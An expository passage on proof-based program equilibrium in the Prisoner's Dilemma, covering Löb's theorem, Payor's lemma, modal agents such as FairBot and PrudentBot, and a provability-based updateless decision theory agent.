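3. **L → □X.** Line 2 supplies the □L that line 1 needs.
4. **L → X.** Line 3 leads from L to □X, and the assumption leads from □X to X.
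5. **□(L→X).** PA has now proved line 4, so necessitation puts a box around it.
6. **L.** Line 5 is the condition that defines L.
7. **X.** This follows from lines 4 and 6.

The proof is finite because it uses the self-referring sentence L instead of spelling out the chain of FairBots reasoning about FairBots. Payor describes L as a way of cutting the loop in which X depends on a proof of X, since L becomes true as soon as it provably implies X.

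### Two FairBots with different code

The argument does not require the two programs to be copies. Barasz and colleagues call the general case a "Löbian circle". Let FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 be separately written programs. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each line below.

1. **(□A→B) and (□B→A).** These are the definitions of the two programs. Each cooperates if the other's cooperation is provable.
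2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** If both statements are provable, then both programs cooperate, by line 1.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** A proof that both cooperate also yields a proof for each one.
4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This joins lines 3 and 2.
5. **A and B.** Löb's theorem applies to line 4.

Since PA proves B, FairBot 1 finds the proof it needs and cooperates. FairBot 2 finds a proof of A and also cooperates. The two programs are also in equilibrium, because neither player can earn more than 2 against a FairBot.

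The rules of the box determine what is provable, and they therefore rule out mutual defection. It looked possible because it is consistent with line 1 if one treats the box as an unknown that might or might not apply to A and B.

The result favours cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects otherwise. PA can prove a statement like □X→X about the action that needs a proof, but not about the default action, because it would first have to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that something is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove it.

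If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, then both defect. The proof is the same five lines, with A and B now standing for defection. With either rule, Löb's theorem implies that both programs take the action they were written to take on finding a proof.

### Different languages and different axioms

FairBot's proof uses only the facts in line 1 about what the two programs do, so the programs can be written in different languages. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with any version of itself that PA can prove follows the same rule.

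FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 can search in different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for both systems to prove everything that a shared core, such as PA, proves, and for the core to be able to prove this. With PA as the core, if PA proves "A and B", then so do both systems, and both programs cooperate. PA can verify this, which gives line 4 again, with the box still meaning provability in PA. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B" in PA, and both programs find it.

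Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, for example if one searches in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second system is still a poor choice, because its extra axiom is false if PA is consistent. A FairBot that used it would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The FairBot would "prove" that this opponent cooperates, when in fact the opponent always defects.

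Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, argues that this kind of cooperation is very sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems, especially if one extends the method from a fixed rule like FairBot's to a general procedure for choosing actions. Intuitively, an agent that is fairly sure of both PA and PA+1 shouldn't care much which it uses, yet the choice can determine whether the agents cooperate. The shared core protects two FairBots from this problem, but not every program that relies on Löb's theorem.

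### Payor's lemma and larger groups

James Payor also found a way to prove cooperation that needs neither the helper sentence nor the third rule. His lemma is:

**If PA proves □(□X→X) → X, then PA proves X.**

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), a post by Andrew Critch, explains the lemma by letting X be "everyone in the group cooperates". The inner part, □X→X, then means that the group is trustworthy in the narrow sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's condition is that the group cooperates whenever it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines, and PA again proves each of them.

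1. **X → (□X→X).** If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, because a true statement is implied by anything.
2. **□X → □(□X→X).** If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. **□(□X→X) → X.** This is the assumption.
4. **□X → X.** Lines 2 and 3 together show that the group is trustworthy.
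5. **□(□X→X).** Necessitation applied to line 4 makes the group verifiably trustworthy.
6. **X.** By lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

Line 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, which would finish the proof at once, but the assumption in line 3 finishes it without Löb's help. Critch puts the whole argument at about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. (The seven-line proof above combines several small steps in some of its lines.)

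Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used the lemma to design agents for groups. He states the result for three agents, each with its own proof system that includes PA. Let E mean "everyone cooperates" and ■X mean "every member's system proves X". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves ■E→E, which says that if every member's system proves that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate.

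If every member's system proves ■E→E, then every member cooperates, so E is true. This shows that ■(■E→E) → E, which is the condition of Payor's lemma with ■ in place of □. The lemma still applies because ■ obeys necessitation and distributivity if each member's box does. So E is provable and everyone cooperates. The argument is the same for any number of agents.

A commenter on the post worried that an agent might cooperate with a group that was never going to cooperate. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent that could prove that ■E is false would also have proved ■E→E, and would cooperate. This can't happen if all the members search in PA, because PA can't prove that E is unprovable. Löb's theorem also shows that PA proves □E→E only if it proves E, so an agent that searches in PA cooperates only when everyone provably does.

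The problem can still return when agents use different proof systems. Suppose one agent searches for proofs in PA+1, and its partner is listed as using PA but always defects. PA proves that the partner defects. PA+1 contains the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PA has no proof that the partner cooperates, and hence that ■E is false. This gives the first agent a proof of ■E→E, so it cooperates and earns 0.

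For two players, the lemma suggests a program that cooperates if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, you cooperate". If A means that the program cooperates and B means that its opponent does, the rule is that A is equivalent to □(□A→B). Another comment on Critch's post shows that this program behaves exactly like FairBot. If PA proves B, it also proves □A→B, so the program cooperates. Conversely, if the program cooperates, the third rule makes its cooperation provable. Distributivity then turns □(□A→B) into □B, so PA proves that the opponent cooperates. So if proof searches have no limit, Payor's approach simplifies the proof without changing how two-player programs behave.

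Payor similarly noticed, after describing five constructions meant to avoid Löb's theorem, that their core mechanism echoes the theorem. In one of them, a group relies on a trusted leader or process that acts only after verifying that everyone will cooperate if it acts. This shortens the reasoning, but Payor warns that the group is open to manipulation if the process verifies carelessly.

The lemma may be more useful for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski points out that Löb's theorem has no straightforward probabilistic counterpart, because a person can be nearly certain that their belief about X is accurate while thinking X very unlikely. Payor's proof uses weaker assumptions about the box, so it may carry over more easily. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) derives a version for a logic that can refer to its own probabilities, though its author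 later added that the post's framing was somewhat confused.

### FairBot against simulating programs

If one player submits a program that proves things and the other submits one that runs its opponent, they might fail to cooperate even though both programs are meant to. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, the simulating program from the previous section, do cooperate, and Oesterheld's 2022 note proves it with Löb's theorem. Let F be "FairBot cooperates" and G be "the grounded program is certain to cooperate". Then:

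1. **□G → F**, by the definition of FairBot.
2. **F → G**, because the grounded program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's cooperation.
3. **□G → G**, from lines 1 and 2.
4. **G**, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot then finds the proof of G and cooperates too. So that proofs in PA can cover a random choice, Oesterheld treats the grounded program as a fixed program that also reads an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the program cooperates at once when the first three bits are 0. A proof can then handle strings that start with three 0s and strings that don't as separate cases, without a theory of probability.

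PrudentBot, which the next section examines, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The grounded program fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.1, the two programs cooperate as long as θ is at most 0.9. If θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and the grounded program cooperates only 10% of the time, so on average PrudentBot earns 1.2 and the grounded program 0.9, instead of 2 each.

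Oesterheld also includes the program CIMCIC, which he credits to Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If ε is at most 1/2 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. So players who want to cooperate don't have to agree on a method beforehand, as long as none submits CliqueBot, which defects against all four.

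### How far the result reaches

Other researchers have since checked this kind of reasoning by machine. Duclaux and colleagues formalised proof-based games in Lean 4, where a small program verifies every step of a proof. Levine reports that an automated process writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The remaining doubts are about how well the model fits real agents.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, which people can't do. Even with a limit on proof length, the search might take impossibly long, because checking every text in order of length multiplies the work with each extra character. Levine lists the length of proof that two FairBots need to cooperate as an open problem.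 Barasz and colleagues thought that governments and companies might resemble their agents more closely than individual people do, but that applying the results to them wouldn't be straightforward either. They claimed only to have shown that a decision theory that cooperates in this way is possible, and left open whether it is practical.

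## Modal agents: working out who cooperates, and why none is best

Each proof in the previous section settled only one match, and someone had to find its steps. Barasz and colleagues showed that FairBot belongs to a class of agents whose matches can all be settled by one routine calculation. They called these modal agents, after modal logic, which studies operators such as "necessarily" and, in this case, "provably". Participants at the April 2013 workshop where the work began called a match between two modal agents "modal combat".

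### What counts as a modal agent

Write X(Y) for the statement "X cooperates with Y", and ↔ for "if and only if". FairBot's rule against an opponent Z is then

FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot).

Every modal agent has a rule of this shape, where the right side is a formula built from "and", "or", "not", "implies" and the box. The formula can mention what Z does against the agent itself and against certain other modal agents, but only inside a box. The agent therefore acts only on what PA can prove about Z's behaviour.

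The other agents in the formula must be simpler than the agent itself, as measured by rank. An agent of rank 0 can refer only to what Z does against the agent itself. An agent of rank 1 can also refer to what Z does against agents of rank 0, and so on. FairBot has rank 0, as do CooperateBot and DefectBot, whose formulas are just "true" and "false". Because ranks only go down, working out one match requires working out only finitely many others. *Infinite modal combat* studies families of agents that break this rule by referring to each other without end. Some of these still cooperate with each other, but the results fail in the most general case.

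The box gives each match exactly one outcome. Without it, rules that depend on each other's actions can allow several outcomes or none, as with the commitments to match or mismatch that Kalai and colleagues considered. When FairBot plays a second FairBot, their actions satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, and substituting one into the other gives A ↔ □□A. A sentence that satisfies such an equation is called a fixed point. By standard theorems of provability logic, a fixed point exists whenever the unknown occurs only inside boxes, and any two fixed points of the same equation are provably equivalent. Barasz and colleagues used these theorems to prove that the outcome of a match between two modal agents depends on their formulas and on nothing else in their code.

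They also proved that a modal agent responds only to its opponent's behaviour. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent, and a modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot does not. If we add a comment to a copy of its code but leave the copy checking for the original text, the two programs make the same move against every opponent. Yet CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against the commented copy, so it is not a modal agent. Behavioural equivalence also makes the usual informal test for robust programs precise.

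### Calculating a match

The calculation uses a method that logicians call Kripke semantics, after Saul Kripke. Picture a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each world every statement is either true or false, and the box follows one rule:

**□X holds at a world if X holds at every lower world.**

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed statement is true there, even □(0 = 1). It represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, □(0 = 1) is false because 0 = 1 is false at world 0. PA is therefore consistent there, but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA and PA+1 are consistent but PA+2 is not, where PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and the pattern continues with one more consistent system at each higher world.

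If all these systems are consistent, the real situation lies above every world in the chain. A match between two modal agents involves only finitely many boxes, so the moves stop changing from some world onwards, and those final moves are the true outcome. PA proves a move if it is the same at every world, and PA+n proves it if it is the same from world n upwards.

FairBot's rule is easy to apply here. At any world, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at every lower world.

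- **FairBot against FairBot.** At world 0 both cooperate, since there is no lower world at which either could have defected. At world 1 both cooperate because both did so at world 0. The same reasoning applies at every later world, so they cooperate throughout, and PA proves that they do.
- **FairBot against DefectBot.** FairBot cooperates at world 0 for the same empty reason. At world 1 it defects, because DefectBot defected at world 0, and it defects at every world after that.

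In the second match, FairBot's move is D only from world 1 upwards, so the proof that it defects needs PA+1. The Löb argument in the previous section gives the same results but is longer.

The fixed point exists and is unique because a boxed statement depends only on lower worlds, so one can fill in the moves from left to right, with only one possible choice at each step. This method is far faster than searching through actual proofs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) mention a program that calculates these outcomes efficiently in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter workshop version of the paper. When Patrick LaVictoire announced the work on LessWrong for Barasz and colleagues, he said he wouldn't enter a proof-searching agent in the program tournament then under way, because it would run out of time. He suggested agents that first check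 whether the opponent is also a modal agent written in an agreed form, and then do the chain calculation.

### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot when it could earn 3. LaVictoire had earlier designed an agent, Masquerade, that defects against CooperateBot, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff had written their program for evaluating matches. They then arrived at PrudentBot, which cooperates with Z if both of these hold:

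- PA proves that Z cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. The second is meant to detect opponents that would cooperate whatever happened.

Proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency. The second test is therefore □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)), where ⊥ stands for a false statement such as 0 = 1 and ¬ means "not". Because this test refers to DefectBot, PrudentBot is an agent of rank 1. On the chain, ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true everywhere else, so what Z does at world 0 doesn't affect the second test. At any world, PrudentBot cooperates if Z cooperates with it at every lower world and defects against DefectBot at every lower world except world 0.

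When PrudentBot plays FairBot, both cooperate at world 0. At world 1, FairBot's test and PrudentBot's first test are met, and PrudentBot's second test passes because it has nothing to check yet. At world 2, the second test checks FairBot's move against DefectBot at world 1. That move is D, so the test is met and both cooperate again. FairBot's later moves against DefectBot are also D, so both cooperate at every world.

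Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 for the same reasons. From world 2 on it defects, because it would cooperate only if CooperateBot had defected against DefectBot at world 1, and CooperateBot never defects.

| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
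| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

When each plays CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot once, PrudentBot earns 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 and FairBot earns 7.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against every modal agent, including itself. At world 0 every box is true, whatever it contains, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. If PA proves that a modal agent Z defects against DefectBot, then Z defects against DefectBot at world 0, and therefore against everyone there. PA then cannot prove that Z cooperates with anyone, so Z cannot pass both tests.

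Moving PrudentBot's second test to PA+1 removes world 0 from it, which is enough when the opponent is FairBot or PrudentBot. Some reasonable opponents take longer to settle, such as a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. It ignores its opponent's move at world 0, so it still cooperates with DefectBot at world 1 and defects only from world 2 on. PrudentBot's second test requires a D at world 1, so the two agents end up defecting against each other. They would cooperate if PrudentBot ran its second test in PA+2.

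LaVictoire and colleagues therefore point out that using a much stronger system in the second test lets the agent cooperate with more opponents without becoming less safe, since the first test still protects it. The agent would also still defect against CooperateBot, though its defection would begin at a higher world.

Two versions of PrudentBot can fail to cooperate for the same reason. In a comment on the announcement, LaVictoire wrote that each agent's second system has to be able to prove the consistency of the other's first system. The ordinary PrudentBot, which uses PA and PA+1, defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with the ordinary one, and also with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. LaVictoire said he would submit a version that uses PA for the first test and PA+N, for some large N,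 for the second.

### Why a simpler agent won't do

Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent, meaning one that consults no third party, both cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot looks ad hoc, but a modal agent needs some reference of this kind to do both.

Suppose X has rank 0. Its rule is X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for some formula φ, so X considers only how Z treats X. If X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then FairBot has found a proof of X(FairBot). PA can verify this proof, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since φ gives the same result for any two provably true statements, X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

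A commenter on the announcement had proposed such an agent. It cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that its move will match its opponent's. At world 0, PA is inconsistent, so the agent defects. CooperateBot cooperates there, so the moves differ and the agent defects at every later world, as intended. The agent's move always matches that of a copy of itself, so the two cooperate from world 1 on. But FairBot also cooperates at world 0, so the agent defects against it at every later world, just as it does against CooperateBot, and FairBot defects in return.

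The commenter blamed FairBot for this. In a world where PA is inconsistent, FairBot really does cooperate with everyone, so defecting against it is the right move. Because the agent defects there, FairBot defects against it at every world above. The person who replied thought a good decision theory should reach mutual cooperation with FairBot, but admitted that this judgement rested on intuition.

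### Opponents that reward the wrong thing

Arbital's *Modal combat*, an explanatory article on a site for mathematics and AI safety, says an ideal agent would never cooperate with a defector, would reach mutual cooperation wherever possible, and would exploit any opponent that can be exploited. No program can do all this against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everything else, so every other program does better against that opponent than X.

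Modal agents cannot react to an opponent's text, which rules out this trick. But an agent can still punish another for how it treats a third party. TrollBot cooperates with Z if PA proves that Z cooperates with DefectBot:

TrollBot(Z) ↔ □Z(DefectBot).

TrollBot defects against any agent that sensibly defects against DefectBot. To get TrollBot's cooperation, an agent has to accept 0 from DefectBot instead of 1. TrollBot even defects against another TrollBot. It cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, so it cooperates with another TrollBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onward.

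The same construction works with any third party. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, then one can build an agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. This agent searches, in a strong enough formal system, for a proof that its opponent makes the same move against W as X does, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. So unless two modal agents make the same move against every modal agent, each has an opponent that cooperates with it and defects against the other, and neither can do at least as well as the other against every opponent.

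Another commenter found that no modal agent can get cooperation from both FairBot and UnfairBot. UnfairBot cooperates with Z if PA proves that Z defects against UnfairBot. CooperateBot gets cooperation from FairBot, and DefectBot gets it from UnfairBot. To get it from both, an agent would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against UnfairBot at every world. But a modal agent makes the same move against both at world 0.

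### Opponents that look the same

JustBot borrows FairBot's judgement. It cooperates with Z if PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot:

JustBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot).

The right-hand side is the same as FairBot's, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, but the best play against each is different. No program can earn more than 2 against FairBot. Against JustBot, a program can earn 3 by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it while it defects against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents must treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, however their code is written. The same indifference to wording lets them cooperate with unfamiliar code.

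WaitFairBot exposes a different limit, which is that a modal agent's formula contains only finitely many boxes. There is one WaitFairBot for each number K, and its rule is

WaitFairBot_K(Z) ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → Z(WaitFairBot_K)),

where □^K means K boxes in a row and ∧ means "and". On the chain, this agent defects at every world from 0 to K. After that, it cooperates if Z has cooperated with it at every lower world from K upwards. It is a FairBot that starts late. Nobody can exploit it, so the best response is to cooperate and earn 2.

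An opponent gets that result only if it cooperates at world K after seeing only defection. The table shows WaitFairBot with K = 1 against the ordinary FairBot and against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2 and so ignores worlds 0 and 1.

| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against WaitFairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
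| Patient FairBot against WaitFairBot | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot against patient FairBot | D | D | C | C |

The patient version succeeds here, but it fails if K is 2 or more. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails once K is large enough. Such an agent settles on defection against DefectBot at some world. If K is higher than that, WaitFairBot plays exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot begins to respond, and they both defect from then on. A stronger proof system only moves the problem to a larger K. CooperateBot gets cooperation from every WaitFairBot, but only because it also cooperates with DefectBot.

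How much these cases matter depends on which opponents one expects to meet. A commenter in the announcement's thread conceded that PrudentBot sometimes ends up in mutual defection when it could have had mutual cooperation, and sometimes cooperates with an opponent it could have exploited, but said that both mistakes happen only against complicated agents that nobody would realistically submit. Barasz and colleagues also did not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal way to define which opponents are natural.

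### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot's one gain over FairBot in the table of matches is the extra point it gets by defecting against CooperateBot. Some readers may prefer FairBot's behaviour, since it repays an opponent that trusts it completely. Barasz and colleagues reply that this treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They ask the reader to imagine having a cold and deciding whether to go out. The reader would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put the reader in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, though cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet hardly anyone would feel bound to go out and infect their friends in return.

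Barasz and colleagues call the example facetious, but use it to argue that the world doesn't come with labels marking which things are agents, and that almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot in some suitable game. LaVictoire wrote in the announcement that an agent shouldn't make "concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them". The economist Ken Binmore had argued in the 1980s that rational players should be able to exploit bad play, though he also rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma altogether.

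The example is persuasive partly because nobody cares how the virus fares. In a program game, a person may have submitted CooperateBot, and exploiting it leaves that person with 0. Barasz and colleagues reply in a note that someone who cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends would have different payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. That is a fair answer within the theory, where the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. But with people the payoffs are usually in doubt, so the example can't show that exploiting a trusting person is right. Barasz and colleagues also allow that one might well negotiate with a virus clever enough to predict its host and mutate accordingly.

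A more damaging objection is that others may judge an agent by how it treats CooperateBot. Commenters on the announcement described two programs, BabyBear and MamaBear, where MamaBear cooperates with an agent if and only if that agent cooperates with BabyBear. Suppose BabyBear is CooperateBot and MamaBear relies on proofs in PA. FairBot then earns 2 from each of them, while PrudentBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from MamaBear. FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well if CooperateBots and MamaBears are equally common, and FairBot does better if MamaBears are more common. Arbital's claim that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot is therefore too strong, if it means that PrudentBot does at least as well against every opponent.

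Another commenter extended this into a ladder of programs, with CooperateBot at the bottom. Each program above it simulates its opponent against the program below and copies the result. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and ends in mutual defection with all the others. With N programs above the bottom, PrudentBot earns 3 + N in total and FairBot earns 2 + 2N, so FairBot is ahead as soon as N is 2. A reply accepted the example but still favored defecting against CooperateBot, arguing that CooperateBots occur naturally and programs like these don't. The choice therefore depends on a guess about the population. The case for exploiting CooperateBot is strong if most unconditional cooperators are rocks and viruses, and weaker if some of them are tests of how an agent treats cooperators.

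The opposite complaint is that PrudentBot isn't harsh enough. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns the same 2 as everyone else, so CooperateBots can spread by chance. A DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, so once more than half the population are CooperateBots, it earns more than 2 on average and can take over. PrudentBots keep CooperateBots out, since a CooperateBot earns 0 against them. But PrudentBots cooperate with FairBots, so FairBots can replace them by chance too and then let CooperateBots in. Newcomers can't replace a population of identical CliqueBots this way, because they earn at most 1 against them.

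The commenter who made this argument thought drift would almost certainly end in mutual defection, which seems too pessimistic if a few PrudentBots survive. PrudentBots earn 3 from every CooperateBot, as DefectBots do, but they earn 2 from FairBots and each other, where DefectBots earn 1. So as CooperateBots spread, PrudentBots should outgrow both FairBots and DefectBots.

### Other standards for a good agent

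Barasz and colleagues left open whether any natural standard of optimality exists for modal agents. They suggested looking beyond the modal framework, at agents whose rules can include statements about every agent. Their example cooperates with Y if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. It would check directly for unexploitability, which PrudentBot's test against DefectBot is meant to detect. They had no results for agents of this kind.

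A later standard compares agents only on problems where the outcome provably depends only on the action taken. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that on these problems an updateless agent built on provability (examined in the next section) does at least as well as any other modal decision theory, provided that its proof system can prove what the other theory would do and what outcome it would get. The result does not extend to opponents like FairBot and UnfairBot, because they respond to what PA can prove about an agent's move, and no modal agent gets the best outcome from both.

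Another approach judges pairs of agents instead of individual agents. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the idea of a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all do better by changing their choices together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players would gain by leaving mutual defection together. When players submit modal agents, FairBot paired with PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium. Neither player can earn more than 2 by switching agents alone, and no joint switch gives one player more without giving the other less. Two FairBots also meet this standard, as do two identical CliqueBots, so it gives little guidance on which agent to write.

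Duclaux and colleagues also look for equilibria among sets of programs, and they add replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. The model therefore accounts for how a program's success depends on the population, an issue that kept coming up in the disputes over TrollBot and CooperateBot. A program that does well in one starting population may do badly in another, so the method compares programs without identifying a best one.

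In a later comment on Arbital's page, someone who had been thinking about decision theory in this setting doubted that any deeply useful form of optimality exists. The commenter had moved on to logical inductors because provability logic is more restrictive. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. The commenter still valued modal combat as a way to study and illustrate a few basic concepts.

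## How a proof-based updateless agent plays these games

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules written for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Updateless decision theory is supposed to handle any decision problem, so an updateless agent should need no special rule for this one. Soares and Fallenstein gave a version of the theory in which the agent, like FairBot, acts on proofs in PA, so we can work out exactly what it does against a copy of itself and against FairBot.

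### The algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein describe the world as a program E that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A that returns a policy. E can run A, contain copies of it, or contain other programs that reason about it. The algorithm receives the code of both programs, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome.
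2. Go through the policies in order. For each one, ask whether PA proves "if A returns this policy, E produces this outcome". Return the first policy for which it does.
3. If there is no such policy, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first policy on the list.

No computer could run this, because step 2 needs a way to tell whether a proof exists at all.

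Using proofs also avoids the need to draw a diagram with the right arrows. Nobody has to specify which parts of the world are copies of the agent, because any proof about what E produces must already account for them. In the blackmail story where the researcher holds the agent's original code, the possible losses are 0, 100 million and 150 million dollars. The algorithm first checks whether paying leads to a loss of 0. It doesn't, since the old copy would pay too and the researcher would deploy the virus. Refusing provably does lead to a loss of 0, so the algorithm returns "refuse".

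### Proofs about choices the agent won't make

The "if" in step 2 causes a problem. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so once PA proves that a program doesn't choose some policy, it also proves that choosing that policy leads to every possible outcome. In an example from Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), it is then true that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

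Suppose a program always returns Low, in a world where High earns 3, Medium earns 2 and Low earns 1. PA proves that the program never returns Medium, so it also proves "if the program returns Medium, it earns 3". Soares and Fallenstein point out that their algorithm may then recommend Medium.

It would be worse if an agent misled itself in this way about its own choices. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can happen to a simpler agent, which finds one provable payoff for each action and then takes the action with the highest. The agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Suppose that when it considers the 10, it checks "then I earn 0" before "then I earn 10", and that PA can work this out from its code. The argument then runs:

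1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. PA then proves that it doesn't take the 10, and so proves "if it takes the 10, it earns 0".
3. The agent finds this proof first, compares 0 with 5, and takes the 5.
4. PA can follow these steps, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

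FairBot cooperates with itself by the same kind of argument, which here makes an agent forgo 5 dollars. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a related failure, in which an agent accepts proofs from an outside searcher and a malicious searcher supplies a valid but misleading one.

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the trap when it evaluates its own program. Suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't choose some policy. PA would then also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so the agent would stop during its first pass through the list. If it stopped at that policy, it would choose a policy that PA had proved it doesn't choose, which is impossible if PA is sound. If it stopped earlier, it would choose another policy that provably leads to the best outcome, and so would get that outcome.

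An older remedy, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for proofs that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Benson-Tilsen proved that his simpler agents need something equivalent to guarantee the best payoff. They must check the best conceivable payoff first for every action. Going through outcomes from best to worst has the same effect.

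He wasn't happy with the remedy. The agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, which would have to judge an action by supposing something they assign probability 0.

### Against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is nothing to observe before acting, so a policy is just a move. Let the agent consider C before D. Its possible payoffs, from best to worst, are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it asks whether PA proves each of these statements, in this order:

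C→3, D→3, C→2, D→2, C→1, D→1, C→0, D→0.

"C→3" is short for "if I cooperate, I earn 3". If none is provable, the agent plays a default move.

The result follows from the previous section's chain of worlds, because at each world PA proves any statement that holds at every lower world. A statement like C→3 fails at a world only if the agent cooperates there and earns something other than 3. Against an exact copy, the agent earns 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

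| World | First statement that passes | Agent | Copy | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C→3 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | D→3 | D | D | 1 |
| 2 | C→2 | C | C | 2 |
| 3 on | C→2 | C | C | 2 |

At world 0, the first statement, C→3, passes because there are no lower worlds to contradict it. At world 1, C→3 fails because the agent cooperated at world 0 and earned 2, while D→3 passes because the agent has not yet defected. At world 2, D→3 fails too, because defecting at world 1 earned 1. C→2 then passes, and nothing at any later world contradicts it. The two agents therefore cooperate, as they should according to the informal argument about twins, though proving that they do requires PA+2.

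The agents don't have to be copies. If two programmers write the same rule in different languages, with the same order of questions and the same proof system, both agents have the same information at each world. So they make the same move at every world, and the table doesn't change.

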